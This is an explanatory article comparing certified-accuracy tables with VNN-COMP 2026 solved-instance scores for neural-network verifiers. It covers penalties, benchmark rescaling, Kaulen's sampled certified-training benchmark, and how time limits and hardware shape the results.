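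The virtual best solver is an imaginary tool that gives the best answer any real tool gave on each instance. CRIL, which publishes the results of a competition for constraints on 0/1 variables, describes it as a solver with a perfect oracle for guessing which entrant will be most efficient. In the example, it would run A on instances 1 to 4 and B on the other two, solving all six with a PAR-2 of 24.5 seconds.

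Comparing the virtual best solver with the best real tool shows how much the tools complement each other. B alone solves five instances, and adding A gains one more. A low-ranked tool that solves a few instances no other tool solves adds more to the virtual best solver's count than a runner-up that solves only instances the winner also solves.

### How VNN-COMP awards points

A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for an unsolved instance. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100:

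$$\text{benchmark score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; 10 \cdot \text{solved} - 150 \cdot \text{penalties})}{\text{points of the best tool}}$$

A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks. The competition dropped its time bonus in 2025, so tools that finish within the time limit get no extra points for speed. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and NNV took 98.3, and both got 10 points.

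One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. SV-COMP, the corresponding competition for ordinary software, is about as strict. According to Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, a tool in the 2026 competition gets 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported violation, but loses 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm, so each error cancels sixteen successes of the same kind. CRIL's competition is stricter and excludes a solver from the ranking in any category where it gave a wrong answer.

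SV-COMP's tasks come with expected results, but the right answers for VNN-COMP's instances usually aren't known beforehand. So when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to provide a valid counterexample.

The competing teams also choose the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. Teams can also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed 7 of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track. Teams have little reason to vote for problems their tools can't handle, though their role in choosing benchmarks doesn't make the results wrong.

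### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 instances and a maximum score of 2,400. The first seven of the 13 tools were:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% |
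| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 60.7% |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The top three were the same in the extended track, with 600.0, 574.0 and 478.0 points out of 600.

Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but finished behind both. It entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks, averaged 91 points on those, and got zero on the other 13. Nearly half of its solved instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP.

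A benchmark score of 100 means no other tool did better, even if many instances remain unsolved. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on Kaulen's certified-training benchmark with 38 of 60 instances solved. On the vision transformers, it solved 123 of 200 but scored 61.5, because a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. If ACT had not competed, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 with the same 123 answers.

### What one penalty and one instance are worth

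On safeNLP, NeuralSAT proved 390 properties and found 573 counterexamples, so it solved 963 of the 1,080 instances, or 89.2%. It also collected 86 penalties, which cover both wrong answers and missing counterexamples. Its points were

$$10 \cdot 963 - 150 \cdot 86 = 9{,}630 - 12{,}900 = -3{,}270$$

and its score for the benchmark was therefore 0. SobolBox, which solved just 203 instances but had no penalties, scored 18.8. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 1,814.7 overall, one point more than PyRAT, and taken third place.

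A heavy penalty is reasonable, since people use a verifier mainly because they can rely on its proofs. But scores can't fall below zero. The first 65 penalties reduced NeuralSAT's safeNLP score to zero, so the other 21 had no effect.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also lost points this way. On a benchmark that tests verifiers for false proofs, it solved 59 of 60 instances but had one penalty, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck solved 53 with no penalty and came first on that benchmark with 530 points.

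Rescaling also has a large effect. The cersyve benchmark, which concerns safety certificates for control systems, has only 12 instances. The best tools solved all 12, so each instance is worth 100/12 = 8.3 points. The best tools also solved all 1,080 instances of safeNLP, so each of those is worth 100/1,080 = 0.09 points. One cersyve instance counts 90 times as much as one safeNLP instance. PyRAT lost 8.3 points for missing 1 instance on cersyve, but only 3.1 points for missing 33 on safeNLP.

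Without rescaling, benchmarks with more instances would instead count for more, and safeNLP would dominate the total because it supplies 32% of all regular-track instances. Neither weighting reflects how important the problems are in practice. The rescaled weighting depends on how many benchmarks people propose, and the unscaled one depends on how many instances each proposer includes.

### Why a counterexample counts as a success

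α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved 100% of safeNLP, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. If we treat the same record as a measurement of the networks, in the style of a certified-accuracy table, they pass on 418 of 1,080 boxes, or 38.7%. Both percentages are correct. A verifier does its job when it gives the right answer, and it would be odd to mark it down because somebody else's network is fragile. A counterexample is also useful to engineers, since it shows them an input on which the network fails. In a certified-accuracy table, the question is how many inputs are safe, and a counterexample settles that question against the network.

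The two kinds of report differ most when every property is false. On another benchmark derived from ACAS Xu, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances and got the full 100 points, although the networks had failed every test. Neither kind of report gives credit for undecided instances.

The word "verified" can be confusing here. Ladner and colleagues list 3,164 instances for α,β-CROWN under the heading "Num Instances Verified", but for more than a third of these the tool found a counterexample.

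VNN-COMP gives proofs and counterexamples equal credit, although a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples. SV-COMP gives double points for proofs, and in 2026 it added a category that counts only "true" answers, alongside an existing one that counts only "false" answers. A similar split would change some rankings in VNN-COMP. PyRAT solved more instances than NeuralSAT overall, but NeuralSAT produced more proofs (1,639 to 1,586). The tool n2v came fourth in counterexamples and tenth in proofs.

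## Can a result of one kind be converted into the other?

Neither a certified accuracy nor a solved-instance count can be calculated from the other alone. The conversion requires information about the individual runs. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, shows how much is needed, because results for the same networks exist in both forms. To build it, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University first ran a verifier on the full test sets of six networks, as one would for a certified-accuracy table, and then picked 60 of those verification problems for the competition.

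### The counts behind a percentage

All six networks come from the certified-training method MTL-IBP. They form three pairs, one each for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255. Each pair has the usual CNN7 and a wide CNN7 with twice as many filters in every convolutional layer. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

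Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and those alone used about 830 hours of machine time. This computing time is the reason for the benchmark. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

For each network, Ladner and colleagues list the clean accuracy, the certified accuracy and the share of timeouts. For the CNN7 at 2/255 these are 83.54%, 66.04% and 6.58%. With 10,000 images, these percentages turn into exact counts:

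| Outcome | Images | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 6,604 | certified accuracy |
| Undecided | 658 | timeouts |
| Misclassified even without a perturbation | 1,646 | 10,000 minus 8,354 correct |
| Correctly classified, but with a counterexample | 1,092 | the remainder |

The last two rows rest on two assumptions. The first is that α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every misclassified image, which should be easy because the clean image is already one. The second is that every run ended in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, with no crashes or "unknown" answers. On those assumptions, α,β-CROWN solved 9,342 of the 10,000 instances, with 6,604 proofs and 2,738 counterexamples.

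The conversion works here only because the table has a timeout column, which most certified-accuracy tables lack. Without it, a reader would know that 1,750 correctly classified images have no proof, but not how many of them have a counterexample. The solved share could be anywhere from 82.50% to 100%.

Conversion is a lot easier when a table also reports accuracy under attack. For the student network of Melis and colleagues, the attack succeeds on 31.61% of the images (counting misclassified ones) and the verifier proves another 65.08% robust, so at least 96.69% are solved.

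### Which network is more robust?

The timeouts also show how far each network's true robust accuracy, RA, could exceed its certified accuracy. For the CNN7 at 2/255, the limits are

$$\frac{6{,}604}{10{,}000} = 66.04\% \;\le\; \mathrm{RA} \;\le\; \frac{6{,}604 + 658}{10{,}000} = 72.62\%$$

If some of the timeouts were on misclassified images, the upper limit would still be valid but higher than necessary. Crashes not counted as timeouts would be a bigger problem because they would raise the true limit.

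The same arithmetic for all six networks gives:

| Setting | Network | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | Share solved | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 6,604 | 2,738 | 658 | 93.42% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 6,028 | 2,539 | 1,433 | 85.67% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 3,549 | 6,317 | 134 | 98.66% | 35.49–36.83% |
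| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 3,460 | 6,408 | 132 | 98.68% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 2,781 | 6,983 | 236 | 97.64% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 2,835 | 6,764 | 401 | 95.99% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results don't show which network in each pair is more robust. At 2/255 the CNN7 leads by 5.76 points in certified accuracy, but its whole range lies inside the wide CNN7's. The true difference could be from 12.34 points in favour of the CNN7 to 8.57 points in favour of the wide one. More test images would help little, because they would reduce only the sampling error, which is already about 1 point. Narrowing the ranges requires deciding more of the undecided images.

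Is it plausible that the wide network is really the more robust one? Suppose that the same fraction p of the undecided images is robust for both networks. They are then equally robust when

$$66.04 + 6.58\,p = 60.28 + 14.33\,p$$

which gives p ≈ 0.74. If more than about three quarters of the undecided images are robust, the wide network wins. The fraction needn't be the same for both networks, of course. But these are images on which α,β-CROWN found no counterexample in 1,000 seconds, so a high fraction is not far-fetched.

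The ranking by certified accuracy is quite uncertain at 2/255 but probably right for the other two pairs, even though their ranges also overlap. At 8/255 the ranges overlap by less than half a point, and the CNN7 stays ahead whenever p is the same for both networks. The wide network could be ahead only if at least 90 of its 132 undecided images were robust and hardly any of the CNN7's were. On TinyImageNet the wide network stays ahead whenever p is the same for both networks.

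The networks rank differently by share of solved instances. The share is highest for the two networks at 8/255, where certified accuracy is little more than half that of the CNN7 at 2/255. Both misclassify more than 4,200 clean images, and each of those images counts as solved. Over all six networks, 23,306 of the 57,006 solved instances (41%) are images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, which can be checked without a verifier. On TinyImageNet, the wide CNN7 has the higher certified accuracy but the lower solved share.

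### From 60,000 instances to 60

α,β-CROWN solved 95.0% of the 60,000 instances in the full test sets. In the competition, it solved 38 of the 60 that Kaulen chose from these, or 63.3%, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. The verifier and the networks are the same in both cases, and most of the drop comes from how Kaulen chose the 60 instances.

Kaulen sorted each network's images into four groups by α,β-CROWN's running time: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts. For each network, the sample contains two images from each of the two fastest groups and three from each of the other two, for totals of 12, 12, 18 and 18 instances. Timeouts make up 5.0% of the full set but 30% of the sample, so α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of the 60 instances, or 70.0%, before the competition began. Sampling therefore accounts for 25 points of the 31.7-point gap between 95.0% and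 63.3%.

The other 6.7 points are a net loss of four instances, which at least three changes could explain. The benchmark's six-hour budget averages 360 seconds per instance, compared with 1,000 in the original runs, though the limits evidently vary, since α,β-CROWN spent 481 seconds solving one instance. The hardware may also have been slower. α,β-CROWN ran on an A10G graphics processor in the competition, whereas Kaulen and colleagues used the much faster H100 to verify the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks in their study. Ladner and colleagues don't name the processor for the 60,000 runs. Finally, those runs used the verifier's standard configuration, while competing teams choose their own settings.

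The competition's run times give some idea of how these changes played out. The 60 instances appear in six blocks of ten, and in each block the last three are mostly unsolved. This is what one would expect if each block covers one network, from its quickest group to its timeouts. If that reading is right, the results by group are:

| Time in the original run | Instances in the sample | Solved by α,β-CROWN in the competition |
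|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 12 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 12 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 18 | 12 |
| Timed out at 1,000 s | 18 | 2 |

The net loss of four then consists of six instances lost and two gained. A shorter time limit or a slower processor can explain the losses but not the gains. On both gained instances, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample within 30 seconds after failing to find one in 1,000 seconds, most likely because the settings were different. Someone would have to repeat the runs, changing one condition at a time, to determine how many of the six losses were due to the time limit, the hardware or the settings.

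Vibecheck found counterexamples for the same two instances, and for a third from the timeout group, in under 10 seconds each. No tool proved any of the 18. So some of the undecided images are not robust, and at least some of the upper limits in the ranges above are too high. But three images from six networks are too few to estimate p for any one network, so the comparison at 2/255 remains unresolved.

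### Reading the sample as if it were a test set

The sample changes the mix of outcomes as well as the solved share:

| | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test sets (60,000) | 42.1% | 52.9% | 5.0% |
| Sample, in the competition (60) | 45.0% | 18.3% | 36.7% |

The sample's share of proofs, 27 out of 60, is close to the full set's 42.1% only by coincidence, so it is not a fair estimate of certified accuracy. The sample contains fewer quick counterexamples and many more timeouts than the full set, and the effects of these two differences on the share of proofs nearly cancel. The 42.1% is also an average over six networks whose certified accuracies range from 27.81% to 66.04%, so it does not give the certified accuracy of any one network.

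The mistake would be much larger for a weaker verifier. SuperSimple, the minimal entry, proved none of the 60 instances. But CROWN, one of its two bounding methods, certified 50.09% of the test images on an MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with settings from earlier work. That network isn't one of the six, but it has the same design and training method, so a certified accuracy near zero is not believable for SuperSimple.

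Kaulen's groups also depend on one verifier, α,β-CROWN. An image is "hard" if it was hard for that tool, and the sample includes 18 of the tool's failures by design. This puts α,β-CROWN at a slight disadvantage on the benchmark, although it still came first.

### Weighting the sample back

Survey statisticians have a standard remedy for a sample that deliberately contains too many of one group. They weight each group by its size in the full population. For one network, let N_g be the number of test images in group g, n_g the number in the sample, and s_g the number of those that a tool solved. The estimated solved share on the full test set is

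$$\hat{S} = \sum_{g} \frac{N_g}{N} \cdot \frac{s_g}{n_g}$$

If s_g counts only proofs, the same formula estimates certified accuracy.

The calculation needs the size of every group for every network, but Ladner and colleagues give only the size of the timeout group. For the CNN7 at 2/255, the other three groups together contain 9,342 images, but the number in each is not reported. The competition's results files don't provide these sizes either, because they cover only the 60 instances, not the 60,000. The sizes would have to come from the log of Kaulen's original runs.

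A rough version is still possible. Pool the six networks, use the results by group from the table above, and let x be the unknown share of all images that originally took between 100 and 1,000 seconds. Under competition conditions, α,β-CROWN would then solve about

$$\hat{S} \approx 95.6\% - \frac{x}{3}$$

of the full test sets. If x is 1%, the estimate is 95.2%, and even if x is 10%, it is 92.2%. Either way, the weighted figure is far closer to the original 95.0% than to 63.3%, as it should be if sampling caused most of the drop.

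The sample is too small to estimate a single network's certified accuracy this way, even with all the group sizes. Seven images represent the 9,342 that α,β-CROWN originally solved for the CNN7 at 2/255, and three represent the 658 timeouts. If the quickest group held 8,000 images (an invented figure), the two in the sample would add 0, 40 or 80 percentage points to the estimate, depending on whether none, one or both have a proof. Kaulen designed the benchmark to challenge verifiers, not to measure networks, so this is not a criticism of it.

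### One array, two summaries

Both kinds of report summarise a three-dimensional array of results, indexed by network, property and verifier. Each cell holds the outcome when one verifier tries to prove one property of one network under a fixed time limit and on fixed hardware. For local robustness, a property is a test image together with a radius.

Certified accuracy is based on the number of test images for which a given verifier proves a given network robust at a given radius. A solved-instance count is the number of network-property pairs in a chosen list for which a given verifier either proves or disproves the property.

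The two counts run over different cells and include different outcomes. Even when they run over the same cells, neither determines the other. Take three invented records for one network, one verifier and ten images:

| Record | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | Certified accuracy | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0% | 6 |

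A and B have the same certified accuracy but different solved counts. B and C have the same solved count but very different certified accuracies.

If a report gives proofs and counterexamples separately, as VNN-COMP does, B and C are easy to tell apart. But a benchmark usually adds up results over several networks, and the total doesn't show which network each result came from. The CORA benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has nine networks, from three data sets and three training methods, with 20 instances for each network. One of its purposes is to test methods that should make networks easier to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the 180 properties and found counterexamples for 127, but these totals don't show which training method produced the networks with the proofs. The results for individual instances would show this, though imprecisely, because there are only 20 images per network.

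In practice, most of the array is empty. A paper on certified training typically reports one verifier's results for its own networks, and Mao and colleagues point out that the certification method varies between papers. The competition reports results for many verifiers, but only on the chosen instances. For example, Vibecheck solved 33 of Kaulen's 60 instances, but its results on the remaining 59,940 instances are unknown, so the six networks' certified accuracy is known under α,β-CROWN but not under Vibecheck.

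If a log recorded the network, image, radius, verifier, outcome and time of every run on a full test set, anyone could use it to compute both certified accuracy and the number of solved instances. They could also compute the results for any shorter time limit on the same machine, since a proof that took 200 seconds would not finish within 100.

### Results that full logs can't convert

Some results can't be converted, however detailed the records, because the runs establish different things. NNV and n2v, two VNN-COMP 2026 entrants from Vanderbilt University, both include a statistical method called conformal prediction, which works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, another entrant, is further from proof. It searches for a network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers "unsat" if the outputs it finds leave no room for a violation.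 Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of small control networks, SobolBox gave 59 "unsat" answers, all in agreement with the stronger tools, and got the full 100 points. The competition gave these answers the same credit as proofs, but they wouldn't belong in a column of certified accuracies, and a reader couldn't tell them from proofs in a log that records only "unsat".

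Certificates from randomized smoothing don't convert either, because they cover the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it.

Other properties are not based on a test set. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of flight situations, and 139 of the 186 instances (74.7%) hold, but that percentage is not a share of flights or of anything else one could sample. In the cersyve benchmark, each property covers a controller's entire bounded state space, so the result for each network is a single yes or no. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, and its designer, Edoardo Manino, made exactly half of them satisfiable so that the right answers would be known. A perfect verifier proves 50 of the 100 properties only because Manino chose that split.

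The safeNLP benchmark is a borderline case. Its boxes come from sentences in a data set, so reporting the share of safe sentences would make sense. But the boxes vary in size with the rewordings of each sentence, and they cover only sentences from the positive class. The share would be a kind of certified accuracy for one of two classes, without a common radius.

A result for an individual image can be partly converted from one norm to another. In d dimensions, a maximum-norm region of radius ε contains the Euclidean ball of radius ε and fits inside the ball of radius ε√d, where √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10. A proof at 2/255 in the maximum norm therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.008, whereas smoothing papers report results at 0.5 and above. To guarantee a Euclidean radius of 0.5 this way, a verifier would have to prove robustness when every pixel can change by half the brightness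 range. Counterexamples don't always carry over either, because one in a corner of the maximum-norm region is outside the smaller ball. Even a complete list of outcomes in one norm therefore gives only loose limits on certified accuracy in the other.

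## How much do time limits and hardware change the result?

Certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier can run on each image and how much the hardware can compute in that time. Most tables report it for only one time limit.

### Certified accuracy at time t

Let τ_i be the time a verifier needs to prove that a network is robust at image i, with τ_i = ∞ if it never finds a proof. Certified accuracy at time t is the share of test images with a proof by then:

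$$\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon, t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tau_i \le t]$$

Certified accuracy never falls as the time limit increases. With a sound and complete verifier, it eventually reaches the true robust accuracy, but running the verifier for that long is impractical. A published figure is the certified accuracy at the time limit the researchers chose.

Formal-methods researchers already draw a version of this curve, called a cactus plot. If the plot counts only proofs, its height at time t is the number of instances with τ_i ≤ t. When the instances make up a whole test set, dividing that height by N gives CA(ε, t). The plots from VNN-COMP don't convert this way, because they also count counterexamples and cover only selected instances.

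Two networks can swap places along the curve. Here is an invented example with a small network and a large one:

| Time allowed per image | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 56.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 s | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| 100 s | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| 1,000 s | 62.0% | 66.0% |

The small network scores one point higher with a limit of 100 seconds, but the large one scores four points higher with a limit of 1,000. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 300 seconds to save computation in their own comparison of architectures, and they warn that this may favour smaller models. The six networks behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark fit this pattern. At 2/255, the wide CNN7 had more than twice as many timeouts as the ordinary one, so extra time could help it more.

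### Limits differ between papers

A limit of 1,000 seconds per image is common in certified training, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses 600 seconds, with a setup otherwise close to that of De Palma and others, who allowed 1,800. A shorter limit can lower a network's certified accuracy but can't raise it. So if a network verified with a 600-second limit scores higher than one verified with an 1,800-second limit, it would also score higher with equal limits, provided the verifier and the machine are the same. If it scores lower, the shorter limit may be the reason.

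Anyone who has the individual run times can correct for a difference in time limits. *FocusBranch* (2026) introduces a verifier for attacks that can change a few pixels by any amount. The team allowed 1,800 seconds per instance on most networks, whereas earlier work had allowed five hours. For one network, their machine couldn't run a rival tool in its usual configuration, so they took the rival's published results and counted every proof that had taken over 1,800 seconds as a timeout. They sensibly left out average run times because the machines were different, but the number of proofs completed within 1,800 seconds also depends on the machine.

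Some papers report average run time alongside accuracy. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which introduced MN-BaB, reports that the verifier ERAN certifies 73.2% of 1,000 digit images on one network, at an average of 38.4 seconds each. One configuration of MN-BaB certifies 71.0% at an average of 21.3 seconds. These averages are more informative than accuracy alone, but they don't show how many images each verifier would certify under a shorter time limit. ERAN may have found most of its proofs quickly and spent nearly all its time on the last few, in which case it might also certify more images than MN-BaB under a short limit.

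### Cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100

To test how much the long time limit matters for comparing networks, Kaulen and colleagues checked whether shorter limits would change each training method's front. A method's front is the set of its networks that no other network from that method beats on both clean and certified accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds left the fronts essentially unchanged. On TinyImageNet, they needed 250 seconds. The table gives the total verification time for MTL-IBP and for SABR, a training method that computes provable bounds over only a small part of each input region:

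| Setting | Method | Hours at 1,000 s | Shorter limit | Hours at the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 100 s | 208 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1,585 | 100 s | 227 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 208 | 250 s | 119 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 888 | 250 s | 445 |

On CIFAR-10, the totals Kaulen and colleagues give amount to savings by factors of 6.3 and 7.0, although they describe the saving as more than tenfold. On TinyImageNet, the saving is about half.

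The totals also imply that a small share of the runs took most of the computing time. The MTL-IBP figure for CIFAR-10 covers ten networks with 10,000 images each, so the average run took 47 seconds with the long limit and 7.5 seconds with the short one. Cutting the limit shortens a run by at most 900 seconds, so at least 4.4% of the runs must have lasted longer than 100 seconds. At most 7.5% can have done so, or the average under the short limit would be higher. With the long limit, about 84% of the computing time was spent on these runs after their first 100 seconds.

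Kaulen and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept rising with longer time limits, and they conclude that papers still need long limits for their final figures. Their experiment supports using short limits to find the best networks, but it doesn't show that a certified accuracy measured with a 100-second limit is directly comparable to one measured with a 1,000-second limit.

Cutting the time limit too far can also change how networks rank. Kaulen and colleagues compared the ranking of networks under CROWN, which does no splitting, with their ranking after the full 1,000 seconds, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.98 at a radius of 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, where branch and bound adds the most proofs. The networks on a front can be quite similar, so small changes can reorder them,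 but CROWN alone predicts the final order poorly at the smaller radius.

These results may not carry over to other verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of verifiers on the program code of neural networks, with a 900-second limit. The verifiers' correct answers were spread fairly evenly over that time. If the spread were perfectly even, a 90-second limit would lose nine tenths of them.

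### Cheap proofs or hard instances?

Kaulen and colleagues want certified training to aim for networks that take little computation to verify. They object to the habit of raising time limits to get a few more proofs, partly because only groups with large computing clusters can take part. The designers of the CORA benchmark in VNN-COMP similarly argue that slow verification is hard to justify, and they set time limits averaging 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast tools.

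The counterargument is that easy instances don't separate good verifiers from mediocre ones. On the CORA benchmark, according to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools solved 152 of 180 instances and SuperSimple, which does no branch and bound, solved 147. On Kaulen's certified-training benchmark, which deliberately includes slow instances and timeouts, the best tools solved 38 and SuperSimple solved 11. The short time limit only partly explains the close result on CORA, because most of the solved instances there are counterexamples that a simple attack finds. Still, readers can learn little about branch and bound from a benchmark on which SuperSimple nearly ties with the winner.

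*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports a similar example from a test of five leading verifiers with a 360-second limit. Seven instances in oval21, an older image benchmark, could each be certified by no more than two of the five. Someone choosing between the verifiers would learn more from these seven than from any number of instances that all five solve.

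Both sides have a point, because they are comparing different things. A researcher who trains hundreds of networks and wants the best one can't spend days on each, and the experiment above suggests that this is seldom necessary. A researcher who develops verifiers needs instances that current tools fail on. For some users, a slow proof is also good enough. If an aircraft will carry the same network for years, a week of computation before certification is not much.

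### Six hours per benchmark

VNN-COMP's cap on each benchmark ties the number of instances to the time for each. For n instances with a limit of T seconds each, it requires

$$n \cdot T \le 21{,}600 \text{ seconds} = 6 \text{ hours}$$

Proposers can spend this on many short runs or a few long ones. Five benchmarks from 2026 use practically the whole budget in different ways:

| Benchmark | Instances | Average limit per instance |
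|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 480 s |
| VGGNet16 (a classifier with 138 million parameters) | 18 | 1,200 s |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 3,600 s |

More instances make the result depend less on which ones were sampled, but longer time limits give tools a chance at harder problems. A script for the TLLVerifyBench benchmark makes this trade-off automatically by including as many networks as fit into six hours at the chosen limit. A six-hour total would allow only 2.16 seconds per image for a full test set of 10,000 images, so no benchmark can reproduce a certified-accuracy table under this rule.

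The organisers need to cap running time because they pay for the machines. A tool that entered every benchmark in 2026 and timed out on every instance would run for 147.5 hours. Kaulen and colleagues spent almost nine times as long verifying the ten MTL-IBP networks in the first row of the table above.

The resulting limits can be arbitrary. For ACAS Xu, the limit of 116 seconds is six hours divided by the number of instances, although Reluplex sometimes took days on these properties. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reuses this limit for one of the ACAS Xu properties. The competition's budget doesn't bind a research paper, but keeping the same limit makes results easier to compare.

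The time limit hardly matters for today's best tools. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances. On one of the harder instances, they took 12.9, 18.1 and 13.1 seconds respectively, while eight of the 13 tools gave no answer within the limit. But the exact limit matters a great deal for SobolBox, which answers "unsat" on the basis of sampling. Its 115 "unsat" answers took roughly 65 to 70 seconds each, so with a 60-second limit and the same settings, it would have solved 42 instances instead of 157.

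### Start-up time and equal-cost machines

VNN-COMP's correction for start-up time matters most where limits are short. ACT takes 10.9 seconds to start, so without the correction it would lose more than half of safeNLP's 20-second limit before doing any work. Speed earns no extra points, so the correction affects the score only when a tool finishes close to the limit.

The correction doesn't remove the actual start-up time. The competition restarts each tool for every instance, so ACT's start-ups on safeNLP total 3.3 hours. Someone verifying a test set can avoid most of this by loading the network once for all the images. Ladner and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions.

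Hardware has the same effect as a change in the time limit. If machine B does every step k times as fast as machine A, then

$$\mathrm{CA}_B(\varepsilon, t) = \mathrm{CA}_A(\varepsilon, k\,t)$$

so a limit of 100 seconds on a machine that is five times as fast is really a limit of 500 seconds. In practice k varies between instances, and memory matters as well as speed. A verifier on a graphics processor (GPU) works on many branch-and-bound subproblems at once, and the number that fit depends on the device and the network. Even on their H100 processors, Kaulen and colleagues could process 1,024 subproblems at a time for the ordinary CNN7 on CIFAR-10 but only 512 for the wide one, and they used 16 on TinyImageNet.

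The three equally priced Amazon machines that VNN-COMP teams choose from differ a good deal:

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |

In 2026 ten teams chose the g5, three chose the m5 and nobody chose the p3. The top eight tools in the regular track all ran on the g5, but this is not strong evidence for GPUs. NNV, which came fifth, uses the GPU only for its statistical method, and the best tool on the m5, SuperSimple, is minimal by design. A CPU tool can also be very fast on small networks: nnenum proved one ACAS Xu property in 0.24 seconds, compared with 1.42 for α,β-CROWN.

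### One query per core, or one per GPU

CPU and GPU tools aren't fully comparable even on equally priced machines. König and colleagues point out that a CPU verifier can run a separate query on each core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole device for one query. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, the verifier OVAL solves up to 2,000 subproblems of a single query in parallel on a GPU.

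Suppose that a CPU tool needs 320 seconds per instance on one core and a GPU tool needs 10 seconds. The GPU tool is 32 times as fast on a single instance, but a machine with 64 cores can run 64 copies of the CPU tool in parallel and finish 720 instances per hour, compared with 360 for the GPU tool. The CPU tool would therefore finish a test set of 10,000 images sooner, but with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, it would not solve any of them.

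VNN-COMP gives each tool one instance at a time, so a CPU tool has to spread each instance over many cores to use the machine fully. König and colleagues suggest that this may be less efficient than running many queries in parallel on one core each. The format therefore rewards solving a single instance quickly more than solving many instances per hour, but a certified-accuracy table requires solving many per hour.

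König and colleagues analyse CPU and GPU verifiers both together and separately, in a study that took about 1 GPU year and 16 CPU years of running time. The separate analysis avoids comparing CPU verifiers unfairly with GPU ones, but it doesn't show which kind of machine someone with a fixed budget should rent.

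## Does a higher certified accuracy mean that certified robustness has improved?

A higher certified accuracy does not necessarily mean that certified robustness has improved. The increase can come from a better training method, but also from a stronger verifier, a longer time limit or more careful tuning. Some networks also score higher only because they give up clean accuracy.

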